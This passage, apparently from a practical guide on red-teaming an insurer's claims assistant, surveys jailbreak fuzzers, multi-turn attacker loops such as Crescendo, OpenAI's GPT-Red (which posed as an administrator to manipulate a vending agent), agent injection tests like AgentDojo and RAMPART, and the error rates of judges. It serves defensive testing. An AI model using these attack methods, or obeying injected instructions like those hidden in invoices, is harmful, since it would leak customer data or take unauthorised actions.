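Even an error rate this low matters, because the fuzzer stops at the first success. At 2.7%, it would hit a false success after an average of 37 harmless replies. It averaged 225 queries on GPT-3.5, so the error rate during the search must have been much lower, perhaps because most replies were plain refusals. But even an error rate of one in a thousand would give a 20% chance of a false success within 225 queries. Someone should therefore read every reply marked as a success before the insurer counts it.

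In the second experiment, errors could also affect which templates the fuzzer developed further. Suppose a new template directly below an original seed gets one false success in 100 replies. Its reward is 0.01, but the minimum raises it to 0.2. A template at the same depth with 40 real successes has a reward of 0.4, which the penalty reduces to 0.2, so the fuzzer would treat the two as equally promising. The insurer could prevent some of these cases by requiring several successes before a template joins the pool.

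The judge must also match the test. LLM-Fuzzer's classifier was trained on replies to unethical questions and would probably rate a friendly estimate of a claim payment as harmless. Every reward would then be zero, and the fuzzer would cycle through the seeds without learning. For the rule about payouts, the insurer needs a judge that can detect payout figures. For the rule about email, the stub's record can replace the judge.

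### The coverage problem

LLM-Fuzzer cannot measure whether an input has reached new code, the signal that guides fuzzers for ordinary software. Tools such as AFL, a widely used fuzzer, insert small markers into a program to record which parts run. Reaching new code counts as progress even when nothing crashes, because a bug may lie further along the same path.

Testers learn almost nothing from code coverage when the target is a language model. The software performs broadly the same calculations, with different numbers, whether the model refuses a request or grants it, so a handful of ordinary questions would run nearly all the code. Most testers could not measure coverage anyway, since the model runs on someone else's servers.

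Some researchers measure test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) tests this approach by starting from 1,000 inputs and keeping altered versions that raise one of three measures of neuron activity. It compares this search with random alteration on how many inputs fool a classifier and how far the quality of generated text falls. Neither outcome is the same as finding a jailbreak. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so the insurer could not use it on a hosted model.

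The usual substitute is the judge's verdict, but a yes-or-no verdict gives little guidance when almost every variant fails. If the first 200 variants all score zero, the scores don't show which came closest. A graded score helps. For the email rule, the insurer could give no points if the assistant never calls the tool, half a point if it tries a forbidden address and the permission check stops it, and a full point if the stub records the email.

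The application around the model is ordinary software, so the insurer can measure test coverage there. It could keep any prompt that leads to a new sequence of tool calls or retrieves a document that no earlier prompt had reached. This would show which parts of the application the attacks have reached, but not that the model has resisted every kind of persuasion.

### Later fuzzers

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that LLM-Fuzzer and other tools of its generation waste queries by altering prompts blindly, because only a few words usually trigger a refusal. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, finds those words by running an open model on the tester's computer. A simple classifier uses that model's internal state to give each prompt a refusal score between 0 and 1. Most pairs of models produced similar refusal rankings, with rank correlations often near 0.9,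 so the score is also a useful guide to a closed model that the tester can't inspect.

TriageFuzz then rewrites only the sensitive parts and uses more of its queries on the most promising versions. Chen and colleagues report that it reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than the methods they compared it with. With 25 queries, it succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. Saving queries matters outside the laboratory because they cost money and, as Chen and colleagues point out, repeated failed jailbreaks can get an account throttled or suspended.

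Other researchers have changed what the fuzzer varies:

- **Combinations of strategies.** *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) represents a test as a row of switches, each turning one attack strategy on or off. The fuzzer favours combinations with high scores and mixes them to make new ones. Twenty strategies would allow more than a million combinations, so trying them all is out of the question.
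- **Chat templates.** These are the markers that tell a model where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) alters them to find jailbreaks. This probably matters most to organisations that run open models themselves, because a hosted service usually adds the markers itself.
- **Injected instructions.** *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) applies fuzzing to prompt injection and reports higher success rates than its initial seeds and other baselines. *AgentVigil* (2025) does the same for indirect injection against agents. It ranks every seed in the pool with a UCB formula, which has an adjustable weight for how strongly to favour seeds with few visits.

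The last group fits the insurer best. Such a fuzzer could vary the text hidden in a repair invoice and use the stub to check whether the email went to the wrong address. Each variant would have to go through the real upload process, which takes longer than sending a chat message. The harness would also need to delete each invoice before uploading the next, or the assistant might retrieve an old attack along with the new one.

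*Exposing the Blind Spots* (Urian, Tecliceanu et al., 2025) describes a prototype feedback fuzzer built at CrowdStrike, a security company. The fuzzer chooses how to alter a prompt based on how well each method has worked so far, and scores replies with rules, a trained classifier and a judge model. In CrowdStrike's internal tests, the refusal rate fell from 0.971 to 0.875 with one configuration, and to 0.681 with another that replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols.

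These figures come from the vendor, CrowdStrike, which does not say how many prompts it used. The comparison is between different alterations, so it doesn't show how much the feedback loop added. Fewer refusals may not mean more successful attacks either, since a model that receives garbled text may reply with something harmless or meaningless. Still, the result suggests that Yu and colleagues dismissed character-level changes a little too quickly. Such changes take little compute, and the insurer could add them to a scanner as a buff.

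### Smaller tools

FuzzyAI, an open-source fuzzer from the security company CyberArk, collects many published jailbreak methods in one program. It has not been updated recently but could still be useful as a source of methods. The insurer would have to maintain the program's connections to model providers, and should record which copy of the code it used, since there is no version number.

Prompt Fuzzer, from the vendor Prompt Security, tests a system prompt by running simulated attacks against it on a model the user chooses. It's a quick way to compare two drafts of the insurer's instructions. It doesn't test the insurer's document search, tools or permission checks, so it can't find most of the failures in the threat model.

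FuzzAI is a set of payload files for the web security scanner ZAP. ZAP's fuzzer can insert each payload into a chosen part of a recorded web request. FuzzAI suits a security team that already uses ZAP and wants to try some prompts against a chat endpoint. The files contain only inputs, so the team also needs a detector.

LLM-Fuzzer is research code. Yu and colleagues planned to release the program openly but share the successful templates only with people who have verified educational email addresses, so a company would have to supply seeds and find its own variants. Of the tools in this section, garak is the safest choice for regular use because NVIDIA still updates it. Before adopting any of the others, the insurer should check the date of the last code change and run the tool once against a dummy target. An adapter may stop working as soon as a provider changes its interface, even though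 an unchanged payload file can remain usable for years.

### Where these tools fall short

Public prompts become less useful as they age. Yu and colleagues describe a jailbreak that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the next. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, call the wider problem dataset rot. Developers fix the behaviour that a well-known set of prompts reveals, and the prompts may also end up in training data. Scores then improve, even as the set becomes less representative of real attacks.

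The insurer can slow this down by keeping its own prompts private, replacing some of them regularly and adding variations. It should also watch for a sudden improvement on public prompts that doesn't appear on its private ones. The two sets need to be similarly difficult for that comparison to mean much.

The other weakness is that a ready-made prompt contains nothing about the application. Sauter concludes in *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, a post for the vendor Promptfoo, that fuzzing LLM applications "is rarely successful". Promptfoo sells a different approach, which generates attacks from a description of the application. Sauter also uses "fuzzing" to mean inserting fixed payloads, so the criticism applies more to scanners and ZAP's files than to LLM-Fuzzer. But a feedback fuzzer has a similar problem. If its seeds and questions all concern dangerous chemicals, rewording them will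 not produce a request for another customer's claim reference.

Derczynski and colleagues also warn against using garak's results as a benchmark, since each user can configure a run differently and a failure in one setting may be acceptable in another. The main advantage of a fixed list is that the insurer can still compare its own releases if it keeps the prompts, buffs, detectors and number of repeats the same. A fuzzer sends different prompts each time, so finding eight weaknesses in March and five in April doesn't show that the assistant has improved.

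Fuzzing is also slower. Testing ten requests with up to 500 queries each could take as many as 5,000 queries, more than the insurer sends in three of its usual runs. At one query every two seconds, that would take nearly three hours. The insurer could send its 300 fixed prompts in every run, use the fuzzer before major releases and after a change of model, and add any confirmed successes to the fixed set.

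## Attacks run by a second model, and tests of agents

LLM-Fuzzer uses a model to reword its templates, but that model never sees the target's replies. An attacker model is given a goal in plain words, sends the target a message, and uses the reply to decide what to try next, much as a person would. This costs more than a fixed scan, and the results are harder to repeat.

### Promptfoo: plugins, strategies and a grader

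Promptfoo starts with the "purpose" setting, which describes what the application does and who may see what. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, plugins generate the test inputs, strategies determine how to deliver them, and an evaluation engine uses a judge model to grade the replies.

Each plugin covers one kind of risk. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 of them, some written for insurers. The hypothetical insurer could use `insurance:data-disclosure` to test for leaks of policyholder data and `bola` to test for attempts to open another customer's record. It would write its own text for the `policy` plugin to test the rule about payouts. The `policy` plugin can use the insurer's own model provider to write attacks, but the other two depend on Promptfoo's servers.

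The threat from the repair invoice is harder to test. Promptfoo's `indirect-prompt-injection` plugin puts hostile text into a variable in the prompt, so the test skips the upload and document search. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* describes a strategy that builds hostile web pages, but only for agents that browse the web.

Strategies fall into three main groups. Static strategies apply a fixed change, such as Base64 encoding. Dynamic strategies use an attacker model to rewrite a single message until it works or the budget runs out. Multi-turn strategies hold a conversation. If five plugins generate ten inputs each, the insurer sends 50 prompts with no strategy. Adding Base64 brings the total to 100. Adding a dynamic strategy starts 50 searches, each of which may send many messages.

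Promptfoo recommends only two strategies for most users, Meta Agent for single messages and Hydra for conversations. Hydra's attacker can reuse what it learned earlier in the scan, so a trick that works in the third test can reappear in the fortieth. This helps find weaknesses, but it means the tests are not independent samples, and their success rate depends partly on the order in which they ran.

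Promptfoo also estimates how much each strategy raises the attack success rate, giving 70–90% for Meta Agent and Hydra and 20–30% for most static strategies. These vendor figures look like rough guidance, since eleven static strategies, from Morse code to video, have the same range.

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security firm NVISO, gives a small independent example. NVISO built a deliberately weak chatbot with a document tool and an email tool, and only the prompt restricted which users could use them. Promptfoo's grader passed 93.33% of the tests, but a manual check found one successful attack that it had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. With an iterative attack strategy, the corrected pass rate was 73.3%.

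One missed break changed the pass rate by 6.67 points, so there must have been 15 tests. The chatbot therefore failed two tests without the strategy and four with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The grader also missed one of the two breaks in the first run, which is more worrying.

### PyRIT's loop, and what five turns cost

Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers assemble the loop themselves from an objective, an attacker model, a target and a scorer, which is PyRIT's name for a detector. In the simplest version, described in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, the attacker writes a message, the target replies, the scorer checks progress, and the loop repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches its turn limit.

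A variant called Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. It adds a second scorer that checks for refusals. When the target refuses, PyRIT backtracks by removing the refused exchange from the conversation and having the attacker try another approach. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack*, the default limits are ten turns and ten backtracks.

Here is an invented run against the claims assistant. The objective is to get the assistant to predict what a claim will pay, and both scorers are language models.

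| Turn | What the attacker tries | What the assistant does | Model calls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general question about claims | Answers | 4 | Continue |
| 2 | A question closer to the customer's damage | Answers | 4 | Continue |
| 3 | A direct request for the figure | Refuses | 3 | Backtrack |
| 4 | A less direct approach | Answers in part | 4 | Continue |
| 5 | A follow-up that builds on turn 4 | Gives a figure | 4 | Stop: objective met |

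A normal turn takes four calls, one each to the attacker, the target, the refusal scorer and the objective scorer. Turn 3 takes three because the target refuses, and a refusal doesn't need to be checked for success. The total is 19 calls for one result, compared with two for a fixed prompt with a judge model.

If the insurer replaced all 1,500 of its single responses with conversations like this one, the calls would rise from 3,000 to 28,500. The assistant alone would receive 7,500 messages, which would take over four hours at one every two seconds. The actual number of calls would be higher, because a reply that uses a tool normally needs at least two model calls, one to request the tool and one to write the answer. Later turns would also use more tokens, because the model processes the earlier conversation again each time.

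Strong targets take the most calls to test, because the loop stops early only when the attack succeeds. If backtracks don't count toward the ten turns, a Crescendo run that never succeeds could make 70 calls, with four for each of ten answered messages and three for each of ten refusals.

The simpler loop has a setting that scores only the last turn. Five turns then take 11 calls instead of 15, but the attacker gets no feedback from the scorer between turns. The scorer could also miss an earlier failure. For example, if the assistant gave a figure in turn two and withdrew it in turn five, the last reply would look fine.

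Backtracking may not work on the insurer's assistant. Crescendo needs a target with an editable history, and an application that stores its own conversations may not let anyone delete a message. Testers could open a new session and send the earlier messages again, but the assistant might answer them differently. The simpler loop avoids this problem, as do four of the five strategies in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, because those four only add to the conversation.

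A run may also fail only because the attack was poor. In one of the sample runs that Microsoft publishes, the attacking model sends a request for a cocktail recipe and then, in its second and last message, an open request for instructions for a firebomb. The target refuses, and the tool reports a failed attack. This result is weak evidence of how the target would respond to a more gradual attack.

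### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

The attackers in PyRIT and Promptfoo mostly follow written instructions. *GPT‑Red*, published on 15 July 2026, describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of showing it correct answers.

The attacker and several defender models train against each other. In each round, the attacker gets a goal, such as making an agent send private data to an outside server. It controls one place where hostile text could plausibly appear, such as a search result or the body of an email. It can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both models then learn from the result, so the attacker has to keep finding new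 methods.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in the technical paper on GPT-Red that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses.

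OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In the price attack, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator, which is a good reason for the insurer's assistant to take a user's role from the login and never from the conversation.

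The special training accounts for only part of the 84%. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without that training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its work after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Anyone with PyRIT and a capable model can revise attacks this way. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios it never considers.

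OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it for attacks. Other organisations benefit only indirectly, through models that OpenAI has trained to resist it. The first was GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The success rate of the stronger injections matters more to an insurer worried about invoices. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that about 3.8% of them still succeeded, which adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Wallace and colleagues note that their version of this test left out the other protections around a real product, so the rate against a finished application should be lower.

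Their paper also shows how an attacker can exploit the scoring. One system prompt banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly use such borderline cases. An attacker that learns from the detector's verdicts will tend to find a flaw in the detector and keep using it, whereas a fixed prompt hits one only by accident.

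### AgentDojo: checking what the agent did

A conversation loop can produce all these attacks and still miss the most important failure in an agent, taking a wrong action. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, based on hands-on tests, praised PyRIT's automation and multi-turn attacks but found it limited at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long tasks. Agent test frameworks give the agent an ordinary job, hide hostile text in something it will read during the job, and check which tools it used.

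*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used example, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack team chat. Each test combines a user task, such as summarising unread emails, with an injection task, such as sending the calendar to an outside server. The framework inserts the attack text at placeholders in the simulated data, placed where outsiders could really write, such as the body of an email. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations in the current version.

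After the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated world. It checks, for instance, whether a transfer took place. No judge model is involved. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, reports three measures:

- how many user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- how many it still completes when there is one
- how often it avoids carrying out the attacker's task.

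The first two serve the same purpose as the ordinary customer questions in the insurer's test set. They would show, for instance, if an assistant had become secure only because it had stopped reading invoices.

AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as a direct user request, to check whether the agent can do the task at all. If the claims assistant can't email an outside address even when a tester tells it to, then its failure to follow the instruction in the invoice doesn't show that it recognised an attack.

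A good score on AgentDojo wouldn't show that the insurer's assistant is safe. The simulated bank has different tools and permissions from the assistant's, and *AgentDojo* describes its original attacks as relatively simple. Where the hostile text appears may matter too. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, using two attack surfaces, to check whether comparisons between models hold when the surface changes. Its title suggests they may not. The insurer would do better to build its own test on the same design. Ten ordinary customer requests and four injection tasks would give 40 combinations, or 200 runs at five attempts each, and the email stub would supply the evidence.

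### RAMPART: agent tests that developers can run

RAMPART, which Microsoft released as open source in May 2026, is a framework for writing such tests against an organisation's own agent. It is built on PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presents PyRIT as a tool for security researchers exploring a finished system, and RAMPART as one for engineers still building theirs. The tests use pytest, the standard testing tool for Python, so they can run alongside the developers' other tests whenever the code changes.

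The insurer has to write an adapter that returns any tool calls along with the assistant's replies. It also needs a "surface", code that places hostile text where the assistant will find it. RAMPART comes with one for OneDrive, but the insurer would have to write its own for the claims portal. A test of the invoice threat might then look like this, with the setup code and the attack text left out:

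```python
@pytest.mark.harm("data_exfiltration")
@pytest.mark.trial(n=5)
async def test_invoice_email(adapter):
    result = await Attacks.xpia(
        inject=portal.inject(payload=hostile_invoice),
        trigger="Please summarise my repair invoice.",
        evaluator=ToolCalled("send_email",
                             recipient=not_on_file),
    ).execute_async(adapter=adapter)
    assert result, result.summary
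```

Microsoft's *XPIA* (cross-prompt injection attack, its term for indirect injection) breaks the test into steps. RAMPART plants the invoice, waits for the document search to index it, and sends the customer's innocent request. It then checks each turn for the forbidden call, and removes the invoice even if the test crashes.

The evaluator in this example looks for an attempt to send email, so the test fails even if the permission check blocks the assistant's email to the repair shop. That is useful for measuring whether the model was fooled, but the insurer's threat model is about emails that are actually sent. To test for those, the insurer would use RAMPART's `SideEffectOccurred` evaluator and have the adapter report what the stub recorded.

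Each test returns one of four statuses, listed in Microsoft's *Results and Reporting*:

| Status | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The agent behaved correctly | It summarised the invoice and emailed nobody |
| UNSAFE | The test detected a violation | It tried to email the repair shop |
| UNDETERMINED | There was too little evidence to tell | The reply looked harmless, but the adapter couldn't see tool calls |
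| ERROR | The infrastructure failed | The test account's login expired |

The UNDETERMINED verdict guards against the common mistake of treating an empty list of tool calls as evidence that the agent called no tools. An adapter that receives only text returns an empty list, and Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that this means "no observations", not "nothing happened". RAMPART therefore changes an injection test's SAFE verdict to UNDETERMINED when the adapter declares that it receives only text and no tool calls were observed.

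This safeguard depends on the adapter accurately declaring what it reports. If the insurer's adapter declares that it reports tool calls but a bug drops them, the verdict stays SAFE. Testers can check for this by asking the assistant a question that requires a policy lookup and confirming that the lookup appears in the result.

RAMPART calculates the attack success rate by dividing the number of UNSAFE results by the number of all results except errors, so UNDETERMINED results can lower the rate. If 100 runs produce 10 UNSAFE, 30 SAFE and 60 UNDETERMINED results, RAMPART reports 10%, although attacks succeeded in 25% of the 40 runs with a clear outcome.

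RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe results, but its documentation is inconsistent about when the group of runs passes. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* states both that any UNSAFE result fails the whole group and that a threshold of 0.8 lets the group pass with 80% safe results. The insurer should find out which rule its version follows by testing a dummy agent that gives an unsafe result once in five attempts.

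Even if the threshold works as described, 80% would be far too lenient for the email rule. An assistant that sends data to a stranger one time in ten would pass a five-attempt test about 92% of the time. The example above leaves the threshold at its default of 100%, but five attempts are still too few to catch such a failure reliably.

RAMPART is still new. Microsoft's *Overview* lists only one attack, indirect injection, though testers can also write "probes", which here are tests that the agent does something it should. RAMPART would complement the insurer's jailbreak tests rather than replace them.

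### A.I.G: scanning what the agent runs on

Attackers can also target the software around an agent. A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source scanner from Tencent, checks AI servers for known vulnerabilities. It also examines agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard* reports that version 4.5.0 covers 130 AI components with 1,888 vulnerability rules. The tool also includes a jailbreak test and scans agents themselves.

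A.I.G would be most useful to the insurer for finding an outdated model server or a dangerous add-on. Its infrastructure scan wouldn't show whether an invoice can mislead the assistant.

The skill scanner's clean results need the same caution as any other tool's. *CVE-2026-84809*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in which the scanner skipped compiled Python files. An attacker could pair harmless source code with a malicious compiled file, and the scanner would report the skill as safe.

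### Fixed probes or adaptive attackers

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours adaptive attackers for finding weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues argue that models trained on a limited collection of attacks can learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes tactics. Testing with a fixed list of attacks has the same limitation. The comparisons in their paper also support giving the attacker feedback, although OpenAI ran those experiments itself, mostly on its own models.

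Fixed probes still have better coverage because they spread the effort evenly over many kinds of attack, while an adaptive attacker may use all its attempts on variations of one idea. Using several strategies helps. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* recommends running a mix to see which ones work, instead of trying to choose the right one in advance.

The insurer can keep the number of model calls manageable by limiting adaptive attacks to the failures it fears most. Twenty conversations for each of the four failures in its threat model would total 80. Without backtracking, ten turns per conversation and four calls per turn would require at most 3,200 calls, about as many as it takes to generate and judge the usual 1,500 responses. For large runs where price matters most, Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy* recommends the standard iterative attack over the more elaborate Meta Agent.

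The main weakness of an adaptive attacker is that its tests are hard to repeat. Its messages vary from run to run, as a fuzzer's prompts do, and a provider may update the attacker model without the insurer noticing. To compare releases, the insurer would have to keep the attacker model, its instructions, the scorer and the turn limit fixed, and run enough conversations to average out the variation.

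Saving successful attacks and replaying them solves only part of this problem. In an early GPT-Red experiment with nine target models, attacks found against one model did not always work on the others. A new version of the assistant may therefore resist the saved attacks without being any safer. Saved conversations are especially likely to stop working, because the attacker's later messages respond to replies that the new version may never produce.

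Attacker models also sometimes refuse to attack. Microsoft therefore recommends using one without content moderation, and its sample code uses a model deployment with "unsafe" in its name. Not every provider will offer the insurer such a model. If the attacker refuses, the harness may send the refusal message to the claims assistant as if it were an attack. The assistant replies politely, the scorer finds no violation, and the harness records a successful defence. The insurer should therefore check the attacker's messages for refusals as well as the target's, and count conversations in which the attacker refused as test errors.

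## Judging whether an attack succeeded, and how often

After each run, the fictional insurer has 1,500 replies and uses a detector to decide which of them show a successful attack. Two detectors can produce very different success rates from the same replies.

### How each kind of detector decides

The detectors that need the least computation search for fixed text. Many look for a refusal and record a hit (a successful attack) if they find none. garak's `MitigationBypass` detector does this with a list of phrases from old ChatGPT refusals. If the claims assistant declines in words that aren't on the list, or replies with gibberish, the detector records a hit.

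Other text detectors look for the bad content itself, so their results depend on their word lists. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, two keyword detectors check the same 20 replies, and one finds no failures while the other finds three. Both could be right, because they look for different kinds of insult.

The marker strings in the fake records rarely cause false alarms, but they miss leaks that the model has paraphrased or encoded. Some jailbreak detectors instead look for a label that the attack tells the model to print. The label shows that the model followed that instruction, but not that it went on to say anything harmful.

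A classifier trained on labelled replies gives each new reply a score. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a hit by default. A lower cut-off would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Classifiers tend to fail on replies unlike those they were trained on.

A judge model reads the reply and applies written instructions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines a judge as a model together with its prompt, so the insurer should test its judge again after changing either. Judge models handle unfamiliar wording better, but they sometimes misapply their instructions. The text they grade can also influence them. If the assistant quotes a hostile invoice, the judge reads the attacker's instructions too.

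Human reviewers set the standard for the other detectors, but they need a clear rule. For example, if the assistant tells a customer that similar damage cost about £2,000 last month, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it has predicted a payout. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and reached 95% agreement. The insurer should write down its rule with some borderline examples, have two people label the same replies, and settle their disagreements before using the labels to test a detector.

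Two numbers describe how a detector performs against such labels. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real hits. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real hits that the detector flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for one trained classifier and three small judge models, using 596 replies that people had labelled:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
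|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 0.810 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.940 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 0.889 | 0.059 |

Of the replies the larger Qwen judge flagged, 94% were real hits, but it missed five out of six hits, which a check of only the flagged replies would not reveal. The comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage, because the replies come from a set built to validate it and Gao did not tune the judges' instructions. A large current model would probably do better as a judge. Even so, the insurer can't assume that its own judge has good recall until someone has labelled a sample of the replies the judge did *not* flag.

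### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these errors in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024). They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard (which tailors its attacks to a description of the application) and Meta's CyberSecEval (which concentrates on code). Each scanner attacked four models, with about 5,000 prompts in total. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

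The table gives the success rates that the scanners reported, rounded to whole percentages. The last column shows the range of error margins that Brokman and colleagues estimated across the four models.

| Scanner and kind of attack | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% | 10.7–17.2% |
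| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 48% | 36% | 51% | 50% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 11% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, code | 252 | 74% | 46% | 82% | 65% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 31% | 9% | 19% | 45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 26% | 0.2–15.6% |
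| CyberSecEval, code | 757 | 10% | 14% | 14% | 20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% | 10.7–14.3% |

Garak has the largest margin, 26%, which according to Brokman and colleagues corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They found PyRIT's judge models the most reliable, but two of the four margins for its multi-turn attacks, 0.1% and 0.2%, look too small. They labelled only 45 of PyRIT's multi-turn conversations, so a single mistake should move the error rate by about two percentage points. The two margins may be fractions printed as percentages (0.2% instead of 20%), in which case PyRIT's lead would shrink or disappear.

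One of Giskard's text detectors wrongly counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, when the model had used it in offering to produce unethical content. A garak detector missed a successful attack because it searched for a label followed by a colon, and the model had left out the colon. In another case, an attack asked for two answers, one normal and one jailbroken. The judge classified the second as harmful but rated the whole reply safe because the first was a refusal. Giskard also marked a plain refusal as a failure because the model that writes its test requirements had invented a rule that the assistant must offer a way to report problems.

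Brokman and colleagues left ambiguous replies out of their labelled set, so the error rate in ordinary use was probably higher than they measured. But they tested versions from the second half of 2024, so the 37% figure shouldn't be used to describe garak today.

### What has changed since

Garak now publishes measurements of its own detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that its developers run detectors on labelled replies and record precision, recall and F1. F1 combines the other two:

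F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

A detector with an F1 above 0.8 rates as excellent, and one with an F1 of 0.2 or below rates as critical. The smaller Qwen judge in Gao's test had high precision but an F1 of only 0.11, so it would rate as critical.

The JSON printed on that page is a template with placeholder values. The real figures are in `detector_metrics_summary.json`, which comes with garak, and the insurer should look up each detector it uses in the copy from its own installed version. The `pass_recall` field is especially useful because it gives the detector's specificity, the share of harmless replies it does not flag, which F1 does not take into account. Some detectors have no entry because nobody has evaluated them. Garak's labels come partly from models, and the labelled replies are not about insurance claims.

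Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, repeated part of the 2024 work with garak 0.13.2. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and scored every reply twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with Grok 4.1 as a judge. In 22 categories, the two scores differed on more than 5% of the replies, and in six of those they differed on more than half. GPT-5.2 served as a referee for the 22 categories, and its verdicts matched the default detectors' 72% of the time and the judge's 89% of the time.

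| Category | Default detector | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Repeating training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

A detector that is wrong 98% of the time would be nearly perfect if its verdicts were reversed, which suggests that its verdicts and the referee's were based on different definitions of success. Improving the detector's accuracy would not fix that. The default detector did better than the judge in four of the 22 categories. Replacing 17 detectors gave slightly higher overall accuracy (89.9%) than replacing all 22 (89.3%), and a majority vote of three judges did no better than Grok alone. Using Grok for everything added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

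The referee can be wrong too. The paper's first author checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. Two models may also make the same mistakes, in which case the 89% is too high.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) instead used 6,642 human labels to test four published safety judges on replies to several kinds of jailbreak. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Averaging the scores of several judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges sometimes all made the same mistake.

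The test behind that result left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The four judges would score much better on a normal mixture of replies. The sample also shows how many false alarms a judge can raise, since by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful.

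False alarms also changed which attack looked best. One attack tries the same request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, and each attempt gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. Schwinn and colleagues show a case in which this attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends a judge with few false positives, even if it understates every success rate. That makes sense for research comparing attacks. The insurer should instead choose a judge with high recall and have people read what it flags, because a reviewer can dismiss a false flag in thirty seconds, while a missed leak may never be noticed.

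### Correcting the success rate for detector error

Suppose the insurer's judge flags 180 of the 1,500 replies, or 12%. Tests on labelled replies have shown that it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Some of the 180 flags are real hits and some are harmless replies that the judge got wrong:

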